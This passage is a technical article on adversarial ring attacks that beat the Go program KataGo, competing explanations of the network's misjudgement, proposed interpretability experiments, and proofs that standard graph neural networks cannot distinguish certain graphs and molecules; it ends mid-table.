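Before the May 2024 network, KataGo's developers had added positions from the latest attacks to its training. The next adversary produced larger, more oblong rings. Wu's explanation suggests why this might work, since a network could learn to recognise familiar rings by their shape and still fail on larger ones. But Tseng and colleagues did not vary ring size while holding everything else fixed, so size may not be what made the attack work.

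In the sample games on the project page, these two later adversaries either won by more than 110 points or lost by between 88 and 281. The losses are large because the adversaries give up most of the board to set up a single capture and have no other way to win.

Pelrine could still carry out the newer attacks by hand, but the first took more than 20 attempts. To beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits, Pelrine had to disguise the decisive threat as an ordinary capture of a few stones at the edge of the ring. With a larger ring, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits after only two failed attempts.

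### A nine-round contest

Starting a small share of games from known ring positions might be too little training. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more intensive defence on a separate copy of KataGo. They trained the copy against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved copy, and repeated this nine times. When training the copy, they played 18% of its games against a fixed adversary, compared with the original 0.08%.

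Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and kept its defences against earlier adversaries. But each new adversary found a different kind of ring fight, changing the location and size of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Human players see these differences as minor and find the right defence about equally easily in each case.

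The last adversary won 42% of its games against the last defended version, even at 65,536 visits. Training the adversary took 26% as much computing as training the defended version.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had taken no part in the contest. It started from an early version that did not use rings, but it too learned to capture them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended network. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the repeated training had made KataGo considerably harder to attack when it could search deeply.

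These results complicate the explanation that Go programs misjudge rings because rings are rare in their training data. Games against ring-building opponents were common in this contest, yet the network still did not learn a method that worked for every ring. This may be because each round contained many examples of only a few kinds of fight. The network could reduce its error by learning those kinds separately, and a general method might have been harder to find.

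KataGo's training method may also contribute to the problem. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that plays only against an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a flawed way of judging groups. They also trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network. It lost to ring attacks too, which weakens the case for blaming convolutions alone.

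KataGo also had a weakness that did not involve a ring. One adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the rules forbade the capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary could use this to rescue a group that should have died. The theory of message passing on loops gives no reason to expect this mistake, so a search guided only by that theory would have missed it.

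### Why ring fights are hard to cover

Wu argues in the Go Magic interview that developers can't remove the weakness by listing every case. A capturing race depends on how many liberties each group has, whether they share any, and how large their eyes are. Some liberties take several moves to fill. Three or four groups can be involved at once, and a fight over repeated captures can change the result.

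The number of cases grows quickly, even in a rough count. Suppose each of two groups has one to ten liberties of its own, the groups share zero to five more, and each group has no eye, a small eye or a large one. That gives 10 × 10 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 5,400 combinations, before considering the size, shape or position of the ring.

Ordinary races have just as many combinations, but KataGo meets them constantly in self-play. If it could count a ring's liberties correctly and apply what it knows about ordinary races, it would not need to learn each ring fight separately. New attacks have repeatedly succeeded, which suggests that this transfer is incomplete. We cannot tell from their success whether the network miscounts liberties, misjudges eyes, or combines the two incorrectly.

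The attacker also has an advantage because it needs only one kind of ring that KataGo misjudges, while a defence has to cover all of them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed adversary took little computing, but in their nine-round contest, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the defences.

### KataGo in 2026

Wu said in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of ring positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination of a large ring and other features can cause another failure. Both statements fit the attack results, since average accuracy on known rings can be high while a determined opponent still finds a position that KataGo misjudges.

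KataGo has also begun using transformer networks. Version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first official release to support them, and its developers describe these models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. The main training run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August. KataGo's strongest reliably rated network is now a transformer, although in mid-September the developers reported training problems that were probably holding the new models back.

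In a transformer, any point on the board can use information from any other point within a single layer. Information about a distant liberty doesn't have to travel from stone to stone, so the first step of Wu's explanation does not apply directly. The network could still learn to pass totals along a group, or use another shortcut that fails on rings. Wu had no firm expectation about whether transformers would do better when proposing the explanation in 2023.

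KataGo's announcements of the new networks give no results for ring positions. Its published ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they might not expose a weakness that all the networks share. Tseng and colleagues attacked only networks from May 2024 or earlier, before the switch, and their own transformer was much weaker than KataGo's current ones. So we can't infer from either source how the new networks handle large rings.

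A human victory over KataGo in 2026 does not settle this either. 강 (2026), in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. Shin received a two-stone handicap, a substantial advantage at that level, and his wins apparently had nothing to do with rings.

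## Whether the Go networks really double-count liberties

Wu's explanation is that KataGo misjudges these groups because they close into a ring, which makes the network count the same liberties more than once. The evidence that the ring causes the misjudgment is strong. Nobody seems to have tested the double-counting directly, and some of the evidence fits other explanations at least as well.

### Breaking the ring without freeing the inner group

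To test the first claim, one has to open the ring while leaving the rest of the fight alone. This is awkward, because a gap in the ring would normally let the inner group escape. But stones in Go connect only along the lines of the grid, so four stones can block each other diagonally, in a shape that players call a crosscut:

```
W B
B W
```

Suppose the upper-right black stone belongs to the group inside a white ring, and the lower-left one is one of the black stones outside. The two white stones touch only diagonally, so the ring is open here. The two black stones also touch only diagonally, so the inner group still cannot get out.

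Wu reports that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared in many positions when an edit broke the ring in this way. This happened whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. Wu was answering a reader who doubted the explanation because KataGo solves other life-and-death problems with liberties on the inside. Those problems contain no large ring, so the explanation predicts that KataGo will solve them. Wu gave one illustration and no numbers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

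Wang and colleagues made a small set of more tightly controlled pairs.

| Source of the position | Difference within the pair | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Colours of two adjacent stones | Dead, with the ring closed or broken |
| A researcher's game against KataGo | Colour of one stone | Dead, with the ring closed or broken |
| Based on a game by the adversary | Position of one stone, by one point | Alive, with the ring closed or unfinished |
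| The same game, as a control | Position of the latest move | Ring broken on both boards |

In the first three pairs, the edit does not change any group's liberties, which groups live, or the best next moves, and it changes the score by at most one point. Yet in each of the first two pairs, many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

The two boards in each pair are equally unusual, so unfamiliarity can't explain the difference. They also have the same correct liberty count, so a network that counted correctly should assess them the same way.

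But any rule that gives wrong answers on rings would produce the same result. The network might double-count eyes instead of liberties, or it might have learned that large rings are safe without counting anything. Wu's estimate of fewer than 0.1% of games covers only large rings that are not already strong for other reasons. If most of the large rings in KataGo's training games were safe, a large ring would have been a good sign of safety.

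It is also unclear what the network treats as a ring. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo can misjudge a group that is one stone short of closing into a ring. Human players often treat two stones as connected when the opponent cannot separate them, and KataGo may do the same. If so, a search for closed rings would miss some of the positions where the network fails.

### Small loops and groups with many arms

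The simplest version of the running-totals explanation, in which the network adds up every incoming total, can't be right. Four stones in a solid square form a ring, and ordinary groups contain many such squares. The network would therefore miscount in almost every game, and training would quickly correct the error.

Wu's version avoids this problem by assuming that the network recognises small loops by their shape, much as generalised belief propagation treats a short loop as a unit. Measuring KataGo's error on rings of increasing size would show at what size this recognition fails, but neither Wu nor Wang and colleagues report such a measurement.

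The other half of the explanation, that the network counts correctly on groups without large rings, also seems too simple. Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones, with no information about liberties, and its users noticed errors on large groups years before the ring attack. In the forum thread *Is it so hard for LZ to understand this?*, a player describes a game in which Leela Zero estimated its chance of winning at up to 90% but missed the danger of filling its own liberty. Raising the search to 10,000 simulated lines of play did not help. Users also collected positions in which it failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture.

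In Wu's experience, such networks count liberties well on small groups and badly on large ones, especially sprawling groups with many arms. A group with many arms and no large ring is shaped like a tree, where running totals give the right answer. If the totals stopped before reaching the end of a long arm, the count would be too low and the network would be too cautious, which is the opposite of overlooking a capture.

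Wu has also described liberty counting in these networks as a collection of rules of thumb that almost always work. Rings would then be one of several rare cases where the rules give a wrong answer. The networks could still be double-counting liberties on rings, but a single simple algorithm would be less likely to explain all their errors.

### The liberty counts that KataGo receives

KataGo's network doesn't have to compute every liberty count itself, because its inputs mark each stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*). Ordinary code computes these marks correctly for rings as well as for other groups. Before the ring attack, Wu had found that giving a network liberty counts seemed to remove its blind spots about groups that were running out of liberties.

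The marks stop at three liberties, so they don't refute the double-counting explanation. For larger numbers, the network has to rely on whatever method it has learned. If a ring and its opponent's group have eight liberties each, the inputs don't show the ring's count until five of its liberties are gone, and by then the race may be lost.

The last few moves before the capture are harder to explain. KataGo often predicted a win with high confidence until one move before it lost the ring, even though its inputs had already marked the ring as having three liberties and then two. If an inflated count were the only problem, these correct inputs should have changed the prediction sooner.

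Double-counted eyes would fit this timing better. Wu has suggested that a network might pass partial evidence of an eye around a ring, count it twice, and treat the group as having two eyes. A group with two real eyes is safe even if those eyes are its only liberties, so a mark for two liberties is consistent with this mistake, but a mark for one liberty contradicts it because two eyes provide at least two liberties. KataGo's confidence often collapsed at about this stage, but its search could also have found the capture by then, so the timing is only weak evidence.

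Wu recommends looking for miscounted eyes first because the results would be easier to interpret. In the training games, a group with two or more eyes is almost always safe, whatever surrounds it, but the effect of extra liberties depends on the opposing groups. A ring without eyes can have many liberties and still die if the stones around it are permanently safe.

The network may also be counting the moves needed to capture a group, which matter to a strong player in a capturing race, rather than the group's empty points. If a group has two liberties but the opponent must make a preparatory move before safely filling one of them, the capture takes three moves. If the network estimates moves in this way, researchers could search its internal values for the exact liberty count and find nothing, even though it was double-counting around rings.

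Another part of the KataGo design weakens the claim that information has to travel from neighbour to neighbour. In several places in the network, Wu added global pooling, which takes the average and the maximum of a channel, a grid with one number for each point on the board. The network uses these results to adjust other channels, adding the same amount at every point.

Pooling by averaging over the board includes each point once, so it can't double-count around a ring. But the average mixes all the groups on the board together, so to count one ring's liberties, the network would first have to mark them in a separate channel. KataGo could therefore use pooling to count correctly, but this doesn't show that it learned to.

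### Attacks on large groups that were not rings

Wang and colleagues examined sample games from throughout the adversary's training and found that it learned to exploit other errors before it exploited rings. After about 220 million training steps, it got KataGo to build a large group with few liberties, then surrounded that group with single stones that KataGo could capture and with fights over repeated captures. The group was sometimes a ring but more often not.

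KataGo often lost these games by filling one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups. Its inputs already marked the group as having two liberties, so the network had the correct count but missed the effect of its next move. This kind of failure can happen without a ring or a wrong liberty count.

This attack almost never worked when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, because searching a few moves ahead was enough to find the capture. From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. Late in training, it learned to cause KataGo's decisive mistake at least three moves before the capture, and it then began to beat versions that searched more.

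So the adversary's choice of rings is not evidence that KataGo judges all other large groups correctly. KataGo may misjudge some of those too, and rings may just be the groups where the mistake comes early enough for search to miss it. The minimal pairs still show that closing a ring itself causes an error, since the rest of the group stays the same.

### Layer 26

To find where the error arises, Wang and colleagues ran the network without search and compared its internal values, called activations, on the paired boards. The version of KataGo they attacked has about 40 layers, each producing 256 channels. Each layer is a block with two convolutions, so information can move two points per layer.

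They first compared nine versions of KataGo on the closed ring from the researcher's game. Four came before the version they had attacked and four after, including two trained on ring positions. The versions differed little up to about layer 11. After that the latest version gradually diverged from the others, with the sharpest change around layers 21 and 22. Training on rings therefore seems to have left the early layers mostly unchanged.

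At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the attacked version and the latest one. When Wang and colleagues then kept the version fixed and compared the closed ring with the broken one, the same channels stood out. They also stood out in the pair built by hand and, more faintly, in the pair where the large group was alive. They showed nothing unusual in the control pair, where the ring was broken on both boards.

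The pattern in these channels suggests that they do not contain the faulty count. Running totals should differ at the stones of the ring, but these channels changed at every point on the board, including points far from the ring. A pooling step would produce this pattern, because it adds the same amount everywhere. The sign of the values also depended on whose turn it was, which would be expected of a channel that records who is winning.

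If the channels record the expected winner, all four results follow. In the first two pairs, breaking the ring changes KataGo's estimate of who is winning, so the channels change. In the third, the group is alive anyway, so the ring affects that estimate less. In the control pair, nothing should change it. The channels would then show the result of the error but not its cause. Wang and colleagues also warn that the problem may not start in layer 26, since the versions begin to differ in earlier layers.

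A fifth pair of boards could distinguish between these possibilities. Neither board would contain a ring, and they would differ only by a small edit that kills an ordinary group and so changes the winner. If the same channels changed across the whole board, they would not be specific to rings.

A difference in activations doesn't identify the algorithm, for two further reasons. First, the network may not use these channels to reach its judgement. Testing this would require copying their values from the broken ring into a run on the closed ring and seeing whether the judgement improved. Second, even an improvement would only show where the information is. Many different calculations could have produced that information, including a doubled liberty count, a doubled eye count or a simple ring detector.

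### Transformers and rings

If the error comes from passing information between neighbours, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues tested this with a 16-layer vision transformer that learned only by playing itself. It trained more slowly than a convolutional network and played worse with the same computing per move. But they estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays at the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals, according to the project page *Vision transformer*.

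The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand with a ring attack. It misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards, where distances are much shorter.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the weakness, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might not have it. This is a serious problem for the claim that the error comes from the limited reach of each layer, but less of a problem for the claim that the networks double-count. A transformer can attend directly to a distant liberty, but it still has to determine which stones belong to the same group, and it might do this in several local steps, adding up partial counts. Alternatively, both kinds of network might have learned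 that rings are safe, which has nothing to do with how information moves through them.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024; this Wu is not KataGo's creator) reports better results with ResTNet, a design that places transformer blocks between convolutional ones. For full-sized Go, the paper compares a network of ten convolutional blocks with a ResTNet of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human amateurs. The adversary then played each network 720 times, from 24 openings that already contained a ring pattern.

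| Test | Convolutions only | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the ring attack succeeded | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Mean squared error on who would own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The second row gives the error in the networks' predictions of who will own each point at the end, on a scale from −1 to 1, where the correct answer is one of the two extremes. A network that predicted 0 everywhere would have an error of 1, and one that always predicted the wrong extreme would have an error of 4. If the figures are averages over the stones of the ring, the convolutional network did much worse than predicting 0 everywhere, and ResTNet did about as well. ResTNet may therefore make fewer confident mistakes without having learned to judge rings reliably.

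The third row concerns ladders, in which the attacker repeatedly leaves a group with one liberty and the group extends in a zigzag across the board until it reaches the edge or a friendly stone. Ladders depend on distant stones but don't require a ring. ResTNet's improvement on both tests suggests that it uses distant information better in general, so the improvement doesn't show that double counting in particular is the problem.

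The 23.91% attack figure may understate ResTNet's weakness, because the adversary had trained only against KataGo. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the same adversary before the adversary adapted to it. Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against ResTNet, and such an adversary could beat it much more often.

Self-play doesn't seem to be necessary for the weakness, because Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games and still lost to most of the ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues had suggested self-play as a likely remaining cause after ruling out convolutions. Large contested rings are rare in human games too, so the result supports the part of Wu's explanation about rare data. The evidence would be stronger if Ju and colleagues had included matching openings with broken rings, since a fairly weak network could lose some of these games for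 reasons unrelated to the rings.

### What researchers have found inside similar networks

Published work shows that related convolutional networks can learn to pass information step by step. In 2023, researchers studied how Leela Zero decides whether a ladder will work. They generated 50 pairs of positions that differed only by a ladder breaker, a single stone in the ladder's path that would let the fleeing group escape. Leela Zero typically gave the attacking move a probability of about 40% without the breaker and 3% with it.

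The researchers then copied activations from the run with the breaker into the run without it. One channel, copied in only the first five of the network's 40 layers, accounted for 79.9% of the change in the network's judgement. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. This shows that Leela Zero uses the channel. The layer 26 comparison included no intervention of this kind.

Leela Zero has no pooling, so information moves at most two points per layer. In one of the positions, information about the ladder breaker needed at least four layers to reach the attacking move, and the network's result was ready almost as soon as that information could arrive. This is good evidence of fast transfer between neighbours. It is less clear how the network computes the result. The researchers traced it back to 154 combinations of layer and channel, which together reproduced less than half of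 the main channel's effect. The channel also responded in the same way when they moved a stone so that there was no ladder.

The study did find one odd behaviour before anyone had seen it in play. The researchers worked out from the weights that Leela Zero uses the top edge of the board to store its assessment of passing, and that activity in the third row from the bottom slightly increases the probability of a pass. They predicted that passing would be more likely in an artificial position with its best moves in that row than in the same position rotated, and it was two to three times more likely. The behaviour is unrelated to rings and would hardly affect a real game, but it shows that researchers can predict an error from a network's weights.

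Nobody has done the same for liberties. In the discussion of Wu's explanation, someone working on Leela Zero mentioned that a group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had made little progress.

Taufeeque and colleagues went further with a much smaller network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban. Apart from some pooling, its layers combine information only from neighbouring squares, and it runs three layers three times before each move. They identified 59 of its 96 main channels as storing planned routes. For example, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will later move right.

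The weights between these channels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it. When Taufeeque and colleagues wiped the stored values of the 59 channels at each step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37. They found similar mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting points.

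This is the clearest example of learned message passing in a game-playing network. If a box can go down and then right, or right and then down, the two paths form a loop. The network's weights make the directions compete at each square, so the stronger one suppresses the other instead of adding to it. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights that cause this competition, both paths remained active, much as dead-end filling leaves both sides of a loop in a maze unfilled.

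Step-by-step message passing therefore doesn't have to fail on loops. Two routes to the same target are common in Sokoban, so training favored a method that combines them correctly. This pressure was much weaker in Go, where large contested rings are rare.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used the mechanism to make the network choose the longer of two paths. The network has no explicit measure of a route's length, and it usually chooses the shorter route only because that one connects the box to the target first. They also found that strengthening the route-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a 40 × 40 puzzle after training only on 10 × 10 ones. Both results came from understanding the weights, but neither involved miscounting on a loop.

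### An experiment that could settle it

No published study seems to have traced the ring failure in Go from the stones to the network's final judgement. A useful first step would need only the network's outputs. Suppose a ring without eyes is in a capturing race against a group with 12 liberties, and the two share no liberties. Researchers could vary the ring's true number of liberties and record the number at which the network starts to judge it safe, then repeat the test with the ring broken by a crosscut.

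| What the network has learned | Broken ring judged safe | Closed ring judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| A correct count | From about 12 liberties | From about 12 liberties |
| Liberties counted twice around a ring | From about 12 liberties | From about 6 liberties |
| Eyes counted twice around a ring | From about 12 liberties | When the ring has one real or partial eye, almost regardless of liberties |
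| Large rings are safe | From about 12 liberties | Always |

Some of the positions needed for this test already exist. According to Wang and colleagues, the ring positions that Wu added to KataGo's training included versions of the same group with different numbers of liberties or eyes. Researchers could run older versions of KataGo, which were never trained on these positions, on them and check which row fits.

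If the second row fitted best, the next step would be to find the running totals. On groups that form a simple line, some channels should hold a value at each stone that grows with the number of liberties on one side of it. On a closed ring, the same values should keep rising past the correct count, and they should take longer to go wrong on larger rings. Information from the far side of a 24-stone ring needs 12 steps to arrive, or about six layers, compared with about 12 layers for a 48-stone ring.

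The decisive test would be to block these channels between two neighbouring stones in every layer, without changing the board. In a line of twelve stones with one liberty each, a block after the fourth stone should make the count worse, giving 4 on one side and 8 on the other. In a closed ring of twelve, a block at any point should make the count correct, because information about each liberty can still reach every stone by the other route, but only once. The other explanations in the table do not predict this difference.

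Leela Zero would be the easier network to start with because it misjudges rings as KataGo does, but has no liberty counts among its inputs and no pooling that could carry information around the block. Researchers could then repeat the experiment on versions of KataGo from before and after the ring training. If blocking the channels still corrected the newer versions' remaining mistakes, the training would have taught them to recognise particular rings without fixing the faulty count.

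## Molecules and graphs that graph networks cannot tell apart

For networks that take a graph as input, we can predict some failures without knowing which algorithm the network learned. For certain pairs of graphs, including pairs of molecules, every standard graph network must give both graphs the same output, whatever its weights. If the right answers differ, the network is wrong about at least one of the graphs.

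### Colour refinement

To classify a whole graph, a graph network finishes its rounds of message passing and then applies a readout function to the final node states h(v, T):

output = readout { h(v, T) for every node v }

The readout is often a sum or average followed by a small neural network, and it ignores the order of the nodes.

Colour refinement, also known as the 1-WL test after Weisfeiler and Leman, follows the same pattern with plain labels instead of learned states. Each node starts with a colour c(v, 0) that stands for its own data, such as a chemical element. In round t it receives a new colour:

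c(v, t) = a unique colour for the pair ( c(v, t − 1), { c(u, t − 1) for every neighbour u of v } )

Two nodes keep the same colour after a round only if they had the same colour before it and the same number of neighbours of each colour. To compare two graphs, we run the procedure on both and count the nodes of each colour after every round. If the counts ever differ, the graphs are different. If the colours stop splitting and the counts still match, the test is inconclusive.

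*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) proved that colour refinement can distinguish any two graphs that a standard graph network can. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) proved the same limit for individual nodes, with any weights.

The proof is by induction on the rounds. Suppose that nodes with the same colour after round t − 1 also have the same state. If two nodes have the same colour after round t, their previous colours matched and so did those of their neighbours. They therefore had the same state and received the same messages. All nodes apply the same functions, so the two nodes' new states are equal.

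Both papers also proved that a graph network with suitable weights can distinguish every pair of graphs that colour refinement can. To do this, its combining function must give different results for different collections of neighbours. Suppose one node has a red and a blue neighbour, and another has two of each. An average or a maximum gives the same result for both nodes, but a sum can separate them. Xu and colleagues therefore used sums in their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN). A minimum or maximum ignores repeats, which prevents double counting on a ring but loses information that the network may need to tell graphs apart.

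Weighting neighbours unequally does not remove the limit if each weight depends only on the colours of the node and that neighbour, according to *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026).

### A ring of six and two triangles

Colour refinement cannot tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes start with the same colour. In both graphs, every node has two neighbours of that colour, so all the nodes receive the same new colour in the first round, and the same happens in every later round. Both graphs therefore end with six nodes of the same colour.

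*Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks* (Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola, 2020) uses a version of this pair. It is a stricter test than comparing one triangle with a ring of six, because a network that sums over all nodes could tell those two apart by size.

Two separate triangles and a ring of six nodes look alike to a standard graph network because all their nodes have the same unrolled tree. Three steps in one direction around a triangle lead back to the starting node, while three steps around the ring lead to the node on the opposite side. The tree shows a node with two neighbours in both cases and doesn't record whether it is the starting node. A standard network therefore can't determine whether a graph is connected.

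The same argument applies to any two graphs of equal size in which all nodes have the same data and the same number of neighbours. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives the example of decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀, and every carbon atom is bonded to three other carbons and one hydrogen. The carbons form a decagonal prism in decaprismane, where the shortest rings have four atoms, and a dodecahedron in dodecahedrane, where the shortest rings have five.

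### Decalin and bicyclopentyl

Sato's other molecular example, decalin and bicyclopentyl, is less symmetrical. Both molecules have the formula C₁₀H₁₈. Decalin has two six-carbon rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-carbon rings joined by a bond. The diagrams leave out the hydrogens, and each number is the final colour of a carbon atom.

Decalin:

```
3 - 2 - 1 - 2 - 3
|       |       |
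3 - 2 - 1 - 2 - 3
```

Bicyclopentyl:

```
3 - 2           2 - 3
|     \       /     |
|       1 - 1       |
|     /       \     |
3 - 2           2 - 3
```

All ten carbons start with the same colour. In the first round, the two atoms with three carbon neighbours separate from the eight with two. In the second round, those eight split into four that touch a colour-1 atom and four that don't. No colour splits after that, because all atoms of the same colour have matching neighbours, in both molecules:

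| Colour | Colours of its carbon neighbours | Atoms in decalin | Atoms in bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adding the hydrogens changes nothing. Colour-1 atoms have one hydrogen each and the others have two, in both molecules.

In both molecules, a walk from a colour-1 atom through colours 2, 3, 3 and 2 reaches a colour-1 atom on the fifth step. In bicyclopentyl this is the starting atom, so the ring closes after five steps. In decalin it is the other colour-1 atom, and the walk needs a sixth step along the shared bond to close the ring. A network that could recognise the starting atom could tell the two molecules apart, but the unrolled tree shows only another atom of colour 1.

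The two molecules differ in several properties that depend on rings:

| Property of the carbon skeleton | Decalin | Bicyclopentyl |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest cycle | 6 | 5 |
| Length of the longest cycle | 10 | 5 |
| Number of cycles | 3 | 2 |
| Bonds whose removal splits the skeleton | 0 | 1 |

Decalin's third cycle runs around the outside of both rings. A standard graph network that takes only the atoms and bonds as input cannot predict the correct values for both molecules in any row of this table.

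### An error that training cannot remove

Suppose a network has to output the length of the shortest cycle. The right answers are 6 for decalin and 5 for bicyclopentyl, but the network must give the same number for both, so it will be wrong by at least 0.5 on one of them.

Training determines only how the error is split between the two molecules. If decalin appears nine times as often as bicyclopentyl, the output with the lowest average squared error is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.9. The network is then off by 0.1 on decalin and by 0.9 on the rarer bicyclopentyl.

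The failure can also be silent, because any confidence score the network outputs is the same for both molecules. A network trained only on decalin could learn to output 6 with near-total confidence, and it would then output 6 with the same confidence for bicyclopentyl.

A graph network's inability to tell two molecules apart causes errors only if the task requires different answers for them. If both molecules belong to the same class, the network can still classify them correctly.

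### Ring properties that standard networks cannot compute

Garg and colleagues say that a network decides a property if it gives different outputs for any two graphs that differ in that property. They prove that standard networks cannot decide the length of the shortest cycle (the girth), the length of the longest cycle, the total number of cycles, whether two cycles share an edge, or the graph's diameter (the greatest distance between any two nodes).

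Some kinds of extra local information do not remove these limits. One design numbers the neighbours of each node so that the node can treat them differently. With some numberings, the network can separate two triangles from a ring of six, but Garg and colleagues found other numberings with which it still fails. They also examined DimeNet, which uses the distances between atoms and the angles between bonds and can separate pairs that the numbered version cannot. They constructed another pair with matching local distances and angles but different cycles, and proved that DimeNet cannot determine the girth or the number of cycles either.

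Standard graph networks are similarly limited in counting small patterns. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) proved that these networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. A copy is induced if its nodes have no edges between them beyond those in the pattern. The networks can count stars, in which several nodes are joined to a central one, when the count also includes copies with extra edges.

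| Pattern | Ring of six | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Central node with two neighbours, ordinary count | 6 | 6 |
| Central node with two neighbours, induced count | 6 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0 | 2 |

The first row depends only on how many neighbours each node has, which one round of messages can determine. The other rows depend on whether the two neighbours are joined to each other. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that, without data on the nodes or edges, colour refinement can make ordinary counts only of stars and pairs of separate edges, which rules out cycles of any length.

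*Rethinking the Expressive Power of GNNs via Graph Biconnectivity* (2023) studies cut edges and cut nodes, each of which splits a graph when removed. An edge is a cut edge exactly when it lies on no cycle. According to the paper, chemical reactions usually break molecules at cut edges and often leave the parts between them intact. The bond between the two rings of bicyclopentyl is a cut edge, while the central bond of decalin is not. The atoms at the ends of these two bonds all have the same colour, so no standard network can classify both bonds correctly.

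One remedy is to compute ring properties with ordinary code and give them to the network. *Edge-Girth as a Structural Edge Feature for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes labelling every edge with the length of the shortest cycle through it. Every carbon–carbon bond in decalin would get a 6. In bicyclopentyl the ring bonds would get a 5, and the bond between the rings would get infinity. The paper contrasts this with giving the network a list of known small patterns, which misses any cycle longer than the largest pattern on the list.

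Another remedy is a more expressive design. *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman* (2023) evaluated one such network on 5,000 random graphs, half of them set aside for testing. The network had to predict how many cycles of a given length pass through each node. For lengths from three to six, its normalised error averaged less than 0.01. Networks can therefore learn to count short cycles from examples when their design allows it.

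### Arrangements of atoms in three dimensions

Networks used in chemistry often receive the positions of the atoms as well as the bonds. A common approach is to join every pair of atoms within a chosen cutoff distance and label each edge with its length. These lengths add a lot of information. For example, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2022), in *Incompleteness of graph neural networks for points clouds in three dimensions*, trained such a network, SchNet, to predict the angles of triangles from distances alone. After two rounds, each corner has information about all three sides, which determine the angles.

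Researchers already knew of arrangements of atoms that these networks confuse when the cutoff is short. Increasing the cutoff resolved all the known cases, which suggested that the distances between all pairs of atoms might be enough to tell arrangements apart. Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti disproved this with pairs of different arrangements that the networks cannot distinguish at any cutoff.

Their basic example compares two arrangements of atoms along a line, each repeating a unit of two V, two W and two C atoms. The V and W atoms are in the same places in both arrangements, but the C atoms are mirrored. In simplified form, each V has a nearer and a farther C and a nearer and a farther W, and each C has a nearer and a farther W. V's nearer C is close to V's nearer W in one arrangement and to V's farther W in the other.

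The network receives every distance but can't compute this relationship. A message from C can indicate that a W is nearby, but not which of V's own W neighbours it is. The network therefore can't determine whether the route from V to C to W ends at the same atom as the direct route from V to W. This is the same problem as in decalin, but with a loop of only three atoms.

Bending the repeating line into a closed ring gives finite examples, and some of the arrangements are chemically plausible. Exact matches are rare because several coordinates must satisfy exact conditions at once, but Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti argue that they also affect predictions for nearby arrangements. Practical models give similar predictions for similar structures, so a model that must give two different arrangements the same energy will also be inaccurate close to either one. The proof does not determine how far this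 region of larger errors extends.

Networks that use angles can separate these pairs. This is consistent with the result for DimeNet because Garg and colleagues used a different pair in which messages travel only along selected edges. Newer designs, such as the one in *A Complete Geometric Message-Passing Architecture for Point Clouds* (2026), are meant to distinguish all arrangements.

### How often the limit matters

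In practice, colour refinement rarely fails to separate two different graphs. Jegelka's survey reports that colour refinement separates any two different trees, so if it fails on two connected graphs, at least one of them contains a cycle. It also separates almost all random graphs, and the share of exceptions approaches zero as the graphs get larger.

Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, tested colour refinement on eleven widely used datasets. After three rounds, it could tell every distinct graph from all the others in ten of them. In the eleventh, a set of 188 molecules called MUTAG, it did so for 96.34%. Zopf also calculated the highest accuracy that any standard network could reach, by giving each group of indistinguishable graphs its most common label.

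| Dataset | Graphs | Identifiable after one round | Identifiable after three rounds | Highest possible accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
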